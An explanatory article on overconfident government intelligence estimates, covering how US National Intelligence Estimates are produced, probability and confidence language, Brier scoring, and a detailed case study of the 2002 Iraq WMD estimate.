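# Overconfident Government Estimates and Independent Competing Assessments

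## What is a government estimate, and when is it overconfident?

A government estimate is a written official judgement about something that is unknown or has not yet happened, such as how soon another state could build a nuclear weapon, whether an army on a border will cross it, or what harm people could do by misusing a new AI model. Governments use estimates because they often have to decide before they can know the facts. An estimate is overconfident when its authors state probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their evidence or track record justifies. The best-known example is the October 2002 American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which the invading forces did not find.

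Critics of such estimates often propose a competing assessment, in which other people independently assess the same question and report to the same decision-makers. Estimates can go wrong in quite different ways, and whether a second assessment helps depends on what went wrong with the first.

### How a National Intelligence Estimate is made

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint and most authoritative written judgement on a question. The November 2007 NIE on Iran's nuclear programme is a good example. The government published its main findings, with an account of the procedure, as the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007). The political scientist Gregory Treverton later used interviews with several of the officials involved to reconstruct how the agencies made the estimate (Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*).

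According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee can request a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence agencies, authorises it. The National Intelligence Council, the DNI's group of senior analysts and outside experts, can also start one. NIEs deal with foreign developments and are not "net assessments", which compare American and foreign strength, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. In the Iranian case, the council decided in late 2006 that its 2005 judgement needed updating. Members of Congress, worried that the administration was preparing for war, then wrote a demand for a "comprehensive" Iran estimate into the defence authorisation act. The council negotiated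 this down to a series of three estimates.

The next step is to set the terms of reference. One of the council's national intelligence officers, each of whom covers a region or a subject, writes down the key questions, says who will draft the estimate and sets the schedule, and the agencies comment. A good deal can go wrong at this stage. For example, the Iran estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert uranium work, and left out the enrichment that Iran had declared as civil. Treverton thinks that policymakers wanted to know something broader, roughly how worried they should be about Iranian nuclear activities of any kind.

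One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, then write a draft, which the council criticises before circulating it. Since the Iraq failure, the agencies that collect intelligence have also had to submit formal reviews of the strengths and weaknesses of their own sources. In the next stage, called coordination, representatives of the agencies go through the text together line by line and assign a level of confidence to each main judgement. The Iran estimate went through several rounds of coordination, each lasting several days. Policymakers take no part, which a declassified CIA description of the process lists as one of its safeguards.

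By early June 2007 the council had a nearly final draft that essentially repeated the 2005 judgement that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. When new intelligence arrived, the team stopped, checked whether Iran might have planted it, and reassessed the old evidence alongside it. The finished estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, plus an annex of alternative explanations for the new information.

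An agency that still disagrees after coordination can record a dissent from all or part of an estimate, but it cannot block the text, whose conclusions count as the official position of the DNI (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The 2007 estimate carried two dissents on its main points. The majority thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013 because it foresaw technical and managerial problems. The Department of Energy and the council had only moderate confidence that the halt in weapons work the agencies had detected covered the whole weapons programme.

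The heads of the agencies give final approval as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the DNI. The board concentrates mostly on the key judgements, the summary at the front that is often the only part decision-makers read. On 27 November 2007 the board chose to lead with what had changed, the judgement "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. Officials briefed President George W. Bush the next day and delivered the estimate to Congress on 1 December. The board had expected its readers to be specialists with security clearances, but Bush, expecting a leak, declassified the key judgements over the weekend. The public debate focused on the opening clause and left out the footnote that defined "program".

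The council says this process normally takes "at least several months," and the Iran estimate took about a year. Agencies sometimes produce joint assessments through a faster process. For the assessment on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, the main authors had less than a week to draft and less than two days to coordinate formally with other agencies, according to CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025). The director of the National Security Agency wrote then that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with how long they had to review the intelligence.

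Officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025 and that the council's output had slowed. NDTV published the story as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* just before the November 2026 midterm elections. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and the DNI's office said that output was close to its historical trend. A fuller version, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds that, according to one official, the CIA recently resumed co-authoring some assessments.

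### Probability and analytic confidence

The key judgements include two measures of uncertainty, probability and analytic confidence. Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, and analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. In the 2007 estimate, high confidence meant that the information was high-quality or that the question allowed a solid answer. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence meant that it was fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility.

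A coin shows the difference between probability and confidence. A fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads, and anyone who has examined it can be highly confident in that judgement because further study would not change it. If the coin is bent, 50% is still the sensible estimate before anyone has tossed it, since nothing known favours either side. But confidence is low, because twenty trial tosses might shift the estimate to 30% or 80%. Confidence can also be high when the probability is extreme, as with the 35 in 36 chance (about 97%) that two fair dice won't both land on six.

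Specialists disagree about the remaining combination, an extreme probability with low confidence. In a research note written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) calls the pairing nonsensical, using an invented case in which analysts say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this. That seems right for invasions, because only strong evidence can raise the probability of a rare event to 95%, and analysts with strong evidence have no reason for low confidence. But a government with no sources inside the army of a stable neighbour can reasonably say that a coup there next week is very unlikely, because coups in stable countries are rare, and that its confidence is low. Treverton argues more generally that analysts should be explicit about probabilities even when their confidence is low.

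American analysts now have a fixed vocabulary for probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties seven levels of likelihood to percentages. Sherman Kent, who once ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, had wanted something similar decades earlier.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
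|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The steps differ in width, with "likely" spanning 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10. The directive sets no such scale for confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about the criteria and seemed to settle on "moderate" for most products.

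The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 estimate, which predates the ban, shows how combining them can confuse readers. It assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable fissile material. A hurried reader could take this to mean a probability well below one half or well above it. Under the present rule, an analyst would write that Iran has probably imported such material, then say in a second sentence that confidence in this judgement is low and why. The ban grew out of guidance in 2013, after senior readers complained that they could not follow the mixed statements. In the university's view, it did not end the confusion.

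Stating the probability and the confidence level in separate sentences does not help if one of them is missing. The famous opening clause of the 2007 estimate gave a confidence level but no probability. Readers had to supply their own number, and they could easily read "high confidence" as something like 95%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

When analysts attach probabilities to their judgements, others can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the judgements prove true. If a well-calibrated agency gives a hundred judgements an 80% probability each, about eighty will prove true, and the twenty or so that prove false don't count against it.

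The usual way to put a single figure on a set of forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write 1 for a statement that proved true and 0 for one that proved false, subtract the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the statements. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both possible outcomes, so that for yes-or-no questions it comes out twice as large.)

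If analysts make ten judgements at 90% and six prove true, each true one scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. At 60%, each true judgement would score 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The analysts at 90% therefore do worse than someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time, who would score 0.25, even though most of their judgements are right.

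When every judgement in a set carries the same probability *p* and a fraction *f* of them prove true, the score equals *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². Here the first term is 0.24 in both cases. The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.09 when *p* is 90% and zero when *p* is 60%.

Analysts can be well calibrated without knowing much. The analysts at 60% are perfectly calibrated, but they gave all ten statements the same probability, so they didn't distinguish the six true statements from the four false ones. A forecaster who gave the true statements 90% and the false ones 10% would score 0.01.

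Much of what governments write can't be scored this way. In the 2007 estimate, "might" and "may" meant that the analysts could not assess the likelihood at all, so statements using those words can't be scored. Nor can a confidence level on its own, since it isn't a probability.

### When an error matters

A bad probability estimate does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose that acting against a threat costs 20 units, whether or not the threat is real, and prevents all the damage. Failing to act against a real threat costs 100 units. If the probability of the threat is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100 × *p*, so acting has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 20%.

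Analysts who say 90% when the evidence supports only 50% are badly overconfident, but with this threshold the government should act at either estimate. A drop from 30% to 10% is half as large but reverses the decision, because the expected cost of waiting falls from 30 to 10 while acting still costs 20.

The threshold depends on the decision being made. If the proposed action is an invasion at a cost of 70, the threshold rises to 70%, and whether the probability is 90% or 50% determines whether to invade. The same estimate may be good enough for a policy of inspections but not nearly good enough for a war. Wording can matter as much as the number behind it. On the scale of Directive 203, a threshold of 20% falls on the line between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the presence of the word "very" determines the decision. A threshold of 70% falls in the middle of "likely", so a decision-maker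 who hears only that word still doesn't know what to do.

Treverton complains that most estimates present a best guess and push unlikely outcomes to the margins, although policy depends on both probability and consequence. He cites Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who looked through 379 declassified NIEs and found one exception. That 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union set out four scenarios for the coming year on a single page, each with a rough probability.

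### Contested, wrong, overconfident or politicised

An estimate is contested when competent people with the same evidence disagree about what it shows, as in the 2007 dissents. The State Department's analysts expected Iran to have the uranium later than the estimate did, while the Department of Energy's analysts disagreed about how much the evidence established. Estimates of intentions are contested more often than estimates of equipment. More reporting could in principle have settled how many centrifuges Iran had, but Iran's leaders may not have known themselves how they would respond to threats and offers.

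Agencies can agree on a judgment without having strong evidence for it. According to ODNI, the National Intelligence Council's 2021 estimate, *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security*, gave the consensus view of all 18 intelligence agencies. Yet the agencies had only low to moderate confidence in their view of what the physical effects of climate change would mean for American interests.

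The simplest failure is plain error, when an estimate turns out to be wrong. A single error shows little about the quality of the work, because sound judgements made with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Establishing overconfidence requires either a series of judgements or a review of the evidence the analysts had at the time. If analysts make ten independent judgements with 90% confidence and four are wrong, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated analysts would get four or more wrong in only about one such set in eighty. A correct estimate can also be overconfident. Analysts who claim 99% confidence on the word of one doubtful source have overstated their case even if the source was telling the truth.

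The two Iran estimates show how hard it is to tell whether a single estimate was overconfident. In 2005 the agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and conceded that the country was less determined than they had been saying. If the later judgement is right, the earlier one was at least partly mistaken. But whether it was overconfident depends on the evidence the analysts had in 2005, and the intelligence that changed their minds began to arrive only in 2007.

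Politicisation means bending an estimate, or the choice of who makes it, towards a wanted policy. Directive 203 prohibits it by barring analysts from letting a preference for a policy influence their judgements. A charge of politicisation concerns motive and procedure, so the eventual outcome cannot prove or refute it. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the people who wrote the 2007 estimate might have meant to tie the president's hands. Bush himself wondered whether they had overcorrected for Iraq, which would be a bias without any policy behind it. Senior intelligence officials went on repeating the main finding into 2012, and Treverton thinks that it stood the test of time. This is evidence that the finding was not mistaken, but it is much weaker evidence about motive.

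Betts observes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that both American parties now make the accusation of politicisation. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised on the ground that they had failed to be independent of political consideration (CIA, 2026). On the same day Senator Warner's office (2026) called the order part of a pattern in which the administration let politics override professional judgement. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views for fear of retaliation. If they are right, politicisation can happen without anyone altering a draft, and a reader of the finished estimate would find no dissent in it.

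## How did the 2002 estimate on Iraq turn thin evidence into firm judgements?

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded dissents from analysts at the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force. Each disputed part of the estimate, and on those parts they were closer to the truth than the majority. The majority told the president and Congress with high confidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons. They said with moderate confidence that it had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and they thought it would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

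After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons of mass destruction, concluded that Iraq had given up its nuclear programme in 1991 and had in all likelihood destroyed its chemical and biological weapons by the end of 1992. The agencies were right mainly about Iraq's missiles, which did fly further than the United Nations allowed. The *Case Study* of Iraq by a presidential commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb (Silberman-Robb commission, 2005) is the fullest account of what went wrong.

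### Three weeks in September

Until September 2002, US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and their last full joint assessment was almost two years old. Congress was debating war, and on 9 September Senator Richard Durbin asked for an NIE. Three other senators wrote similar letters by the 17th. The official in charge finished the estimate in three weeks. An Energy Department analyst said the process normally takes four to six months (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2004, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*).

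The drafters saved time by pasting in passages from earlier papers. A State Department analyst complained that even a two-day meeting was too short to examine the reasoning behind the drafts, because it had to cover every kind of weapon as well as doctrine and terrorism. One of his colleagues disagreed with the majority about Iraq's drones but said he never joined the Air Force's dissent because the process moved so quickly.

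The Senate committee nevertheless concluded that haste had caused none of the fundamental flaws. Most of the analysts it interviewed said more time would have changed their wording but not their main judgements. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes supports this conclusion, because the agencies had been arguing for well over a year when the senators wrote their letters and were no closer to agreement.

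### What the analysts already believed

Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before and were determined not to be fooled again. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 it admitted to having made 30,165.

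After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the CIA had no dedicated source of its own in the country reporting on the weapons. The agencies stayed fairly cautious for a time, and in December 2000 they still thought that Iraq had not taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. The Silberman-Robb commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but it objected that this suspicion became a presumption, so that analysts came to want proof that the weapons did not exist.

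### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The tubes were 81 millimetres across. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. It argued that the alloy, dimensions, price and tight tolerances (limits on how far each tube could deviate from the design) far exceeded what any other use required.

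The obvious alternative use for the tubes was in rockets. For this the CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81. Its tubes were made of the same alloy as the tubes in question and had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. Iraq had declared its use of the alloy to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001.

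In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make its Nasser rocket. The agency rejected the idea as unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Energy Department, where the government's nuclear specialists worked, thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for good centrifuges. Its laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with German help. It used carbon-fibre rotors and had four to five times the capacity of a machine made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed to run 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube machines to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, more than any country trying to build a bomb in secret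 had ever run.

The CIA had a fair reply to part of this, arguing that Iraq would build what it could, and that the only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help used old designs with thick aluminium rotors. The Energy Department answered that the inventor of one of these designs had never got it past a pilot plant, and that the other needed thinner walls to work well.

Other details were weaker than they looked. The tolerances seemed too strict for a rocket, but they were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes before using them as rotors, which made it odd to pay for precision beforehand. The NIE cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

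The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It traced the strict specifications largely to engineers who were under pressure to make the rockets more accurate and had no time to find out why they missed. This explanation left some questions open, because Iraq was at the same time accepting poorer home-made tubes for the same rocket.

Every agency agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it told policymakers about the dispute. But this was weak evidence that Iraq had bought the tubes for centrifuges, because they fit another purpose exactly. The Silberman-Robb commission considered this the least excusable of the errors because anyone could have looked up the relevant facts.

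### Why the Energy Department joined the majority

The Energy Department accepted the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the main evidence, the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes and was the only agency to dissent from the judgement. The bureau thought the evidence showed "at most, a limited" effort.

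The department's stated grounds were that Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, had reassembled some of its nuclear scientists, was active at suspect sites and had sought uranium in Africa. None of this was strong. Nobody had evidence that Iraq had obtained the machinery, and the department conceded that nothing tied the magnets to a nuclear programme. The uranium claim rested largely on papers about a sale by Niger, and these turned out to be forgeries. One of them dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. No other agency gave the uranium reports much weight.

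The Energy Department's analyst told the commission that nobody had pressured him, but he also said "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." A former senior intelligence officer thought the position made sense politically but not in substance.

Nearly all the agencies agreed on the most important question in the estimate, but for different reasons. Most of them found the tubes compelling evidence. The department that knew most about centrifuges did not, and based its agreement partly on reports that the others discounted. The weakness of the case would have been easier to see if the agencies had voted on each piece of evidence separately.

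### Curveball

The agencies depended on one man for their evidence on biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him. It did nothing to check him because it saw itself as a conduit and thought analysts should judge a source's credibility. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him.

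There were warnings about the source. The only American who met him before the war, in May 2000, noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In 2001 the handlers reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the path his trailers were supposed to take.

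The CIA's weapons analysts kept believing him because his descriptions were detailed and the plants he described were technically feasible. This showed that he understood the equipment, but not that he had seen Iraq use it.

Readers of the NIE could not have known any of this. It attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources" and called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. Each of the other sources had supplied a single report, and one later retracted his story. The Pentagon had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again within months.

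A hypothetical example shows why the number of sources matters. Suppose analysts start at even odds that mobile plants exist, and a report of the plants is twice as likely if they exist as if they don't. Three reports from unconnected people raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three come from one man who is either honest or lying throughout, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%, no matter how many more reports he makes.

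After the NIE came out, CIA officers who dealt with the foreign intelligence service argued against relying on Curveball. Their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used the story at the UN in February 2003. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

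### The drones

The agencies judged by analogy that Iraq's small unmanned aircraft were "probably" meant to deliver biological agents. Iraq had admitted once planning to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft for spreading such agents. Analysts assumed that a later project, based on a jet trainer, had replaced the MiG, and when one of the trainers crashed in 2000, they assumed that the small drones had replaced the trainer. Only one human source said the small drones were meant for this purpose.

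The Air Force's director of intelligence dissented. He thought that drones of this size were mainly for reconnaissance, and that Iraq was probably not building them to carry biological agents, though any drone can. The Iraq Survey Group later reached much the same view. The NIE said little about reconnaissance because its subject was weapons of mass destruction, but a reader could easily conclude that analysts had considered the idea and rejected it.

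The agencies also wrote that Iraq might use the drones against the United States, because an Iraqi purchasing agent had ordered mapping software that covered only American territory. He said he had ordered it without understanding what the package contained. A CIA analyst stopped thinking he was lying after finding that an earlier version of the supplier's website had offered the maps as he described. Several colleagues then wanted to soften the statement that the order "strongly suggests" an interest in American targets. George Tenet, who headed the agencies, learned of their concern only after the board had approved the estimate, and he left "strongly" in. By January 2003 the agencies had stopped claiming that the order showed intent.

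### How uncertain judgements pile up

The Silberman-Robb commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Its clearest example is the chemical weapons estimate. Satellite pictures from spring 2002 showed a type of tanker truck that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts inferred that these trucks, too, were moving chemical munitions. Because they saw so many trucks, they inferred that Iraq had already issued chemical weapons to its forces. From this they inferred that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. All these inferences depended on the trucks, which could equally have been carrying water for firefighting.

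Even the increase in activity was doubtful. The United States had begun photographing many more Iraqi sites in March 2002, and some analysts who did not know this took the additional pictures of trucks as a sign that there were more trucks.

Arithmetic shows how quickly doubts add up in an argument of this kind. Suppose that a conclusion needs five links to hold, and that each has an 80% probability independently of the others. The probability that the chain holds falls with each link, from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%:

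0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Analysts who treat the first four links as settled and report only their doubt about the fifth will say 80%. Although that is an honest estimate for the fifth link, it is far too high for a conclusion that depends on all five.

The 33% is the probability that this particular argument holds, and the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. The five links may also depend on one another. If a single assumption decides all of them, the probability for the whole chain can be as high as 80%. Something like this was true of Iraq, where the belief that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons made every link look stronger. But then the estimate is only as reliable as that belief, and analysts should say so.

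Layering also happened over time. In 1999 the agencies put Iraq's chemical stockpile at between 10 and 100 metric tons, mainly because its records did not add up. In 2002 they used the top of that range as the bottom of a new one, 100 to 500 tons. Judgements about one type of weapon also affected judgements about another. A chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports reversed that shift. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

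### When finding nothing counts as proof of hiding

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but CIA and Army analysts both called this a cover story. When satellite images did not show a mobile plant where a source had placed it, analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

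Good concealment can make a failed search weak evidence against the weapons, but it can't make the failure evidence that they exist. Suppose analysts start out 80% sure that Iraq has the weapons, and a search would miss them 70% of the time. If there are no weapons, the search always finds nothing. After a failed search, the probability that the weapons exist should be (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1), or about 74%. If a search would miss them 95% of the time, the probability is about 79%, and it never rises above the original 80% however well Iraq hides them.

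Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors was separate evidence that did point towards hidden weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted to be rid of sanctions but feared letting Iran see that he was defenceless. The agencies never considered that he might be bluffing.

### From the text to the public

The NIE conceded in its main text that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, but its key judgements stated flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts later told the Senate committee that "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate. Another analyst wished someone had qualified the sentence saying that Iraq was "vigorously" trying to obtain uranium in Africa. A State Department analyst said the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgements properly.

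*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that John McLaughlin, the acting head of the agencies in 2004, accepted that the key judgements lacked qualifications but said that anyone who read the whole document would find plenty to debate. He was right, but that is little help to readers who have only the summary. Even the full text would not have revealed how much depended on Curveball.

The public learned less about the agencies' doubts than officials did. Durbin had asked for an unclassified summary, and in early October 2002 the government released a White Paper on Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee found that the White Paper omitted many of the phrases that marked statements as judgements, so the public read them as fact. It also omitted the names of the dissenting agencies and the admission about the chemical stockpile. According to Kerr, some later classified papers left out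 the State Department's description of the African uranium reports as "highly dubious". The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) adds that members of the administration left caveats and probabilities out of their own statements.

Something similar happened in Britain, where the government published a dossier in September 2002 in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the country's national assessments. The committee had been more careful about the tubes than most American agencies, noting that it had no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme. But the 2004 review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the dossier gave readers the impression of fuller and firmer intelligence than existed. It also criticised the claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, because the dossier did not explain what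 kind of weapons these were.

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had written in his foreword to the dossier that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

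### Would better methods have changed the answer?

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis accepted most of the inquiries' criticisms of the analysts' methods, but thought the inquiries overstated what better methods could have achieved. He argued that better methods would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their conclusion, because it was more plausible than any alternative. Saddam had built weapons of mass destruction, used them and hidden them, and he put up with years of sanctions instead of cooperating fully with the inspectors.

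This view has considerable support, some of it from the inquiries. The Silberman-Robb commission doubted that a study of Iraqi politics would have changed the agencies' minds. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had the weapons, as did many of Saddam's generals, who were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that it had none. Probably only six or seven senior officials had known of his decision.

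But Jervis's argument works better for some judgements than for others, and best for the claim that Iraq still had some old chemical weapons. Iraq's accounts of its weapons had gaps and it behaved as if it had something to hide, so careful analysts would probably still have thought this likely.

It is much weaker for the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Apart from the tubes, the agencies had little evidence that they had not already had in December 2000, when they took a milder view. Better technical work on the tubes would probably have brought most of them back to that view. The same goes for biological weapons, where the move from "could have" to "has" depended largely on Curveball, and for renewed chemical production, where the claim depended on the trucks. In these cases, better methods would have changed the agencies' conclusions as well as their confidence.

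Less certainty could have mattered even if the best guess had stayed the same, since an estimate can be firm enough to justify inspections but not an invasion. But it might not have changed the decision in 2002. Vice President Dick Cheney had declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the agencies finished the NIE, and Congress, not the administration, had requested the estimate.

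New evidence might also have changed the estimate's judgements. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and about two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment judged the inspectors' picture of Iraq's programmes to be generally accurate.

### Political pressure

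The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments, and every analyst it asked denied altering a judgement for political reasons. The Senate committee also found no attempt by officials to make analysts change their judgements. In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion, and Chilcot found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier.

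Three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed. In an additional view that Kerr describes, they argued that officials had pressured analysts by announcing conclusions before the NIE existed and by repeatedly asking them to revise their work. The committee had also put off two relevant questions until a second phase. One was whether the intelligence supported officials' public statements. The other concerned the Pentagon's policy office, where a small group had made its own case for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

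The Carnegie Endowment doubts that poor methods alone can explain why assessments that had been generally cautious changed so sharply in 2002. The dates only partly support this argument. Estimates of the biological threat began to rise in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA settled on its view of the tubes in 2001. The chemical judgement did change in 2002, but the number of satellite pictures also changed that year. The strongest sign of political influence is the Energy Department analyst's remark about what his department did not want to say before a war.

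Analysts' denials are good evidence that nobody ordered them to change a text, but weaker evidence about which ideas they felt free to pursue. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The national intelligence officer for the region told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish one, even as a red-team exercise.

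## Are official estimates overconfident in general?

The Iraq estimate was badly overconfident, but it was a single estimate, and people remember it because it failed. Researchers who have scored large numbers of official judgements have found everything from excess caution to overconfidence so severe that the officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. Reviewed forecasts from one Canadian office did best, and officials answering surveys on their own did very badly. The results for American intelligence reports are mixed.

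### Why inquiries into failures cannot answer the question

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries examine little except failures. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agency makes 1,000 judgements with 90% confidence. About 100 will be false. If ten of those lead to disasters, ten inquiries will each find that the agency was confident of something false. An inquiry would find the same at an agency whose 90% judgements came true only 60% of the time. Inquiries can't tell the two agencies apart because they don't count the judgements that proved true.

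Investigators also know how events turned out, which makes the right answer look easier to find than it was. By 2004 anyone could see that the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket mattered more than almost anything else in the file on the aluminium tubes. An analyst in 2001 had to pick that fact out from many others without knowing which would matter. Analysts can still be at fault, as they were over the tubes.

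The alternative is to score every estimate, good or bad. Abbot Smith once thought he could count the right and wrong judgements in the NIEs and work out how often they were right. He tried, but "it proved to be impossible", he recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article the CIA released in 1994. Later researchers have scored parts of the record.

### The Canadian forecasts

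The most encouraging results come from a Canadian government unit that writes assessments for senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division attached probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports omitted the numbers. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had outside experts establish what had happened and scored 1,514 of the forecasts.

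The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, against the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. The score breaks down into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The 0.240 is what a forecaster would score by giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Analysts reduced that score by 0.182, or about three-quarters, by distinguishing the events that would happen from those that would not. The 0.016 is the penalty for poor calibration. Its square root is about 0.13, which means the stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points.

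Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes shrank it to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasting records.

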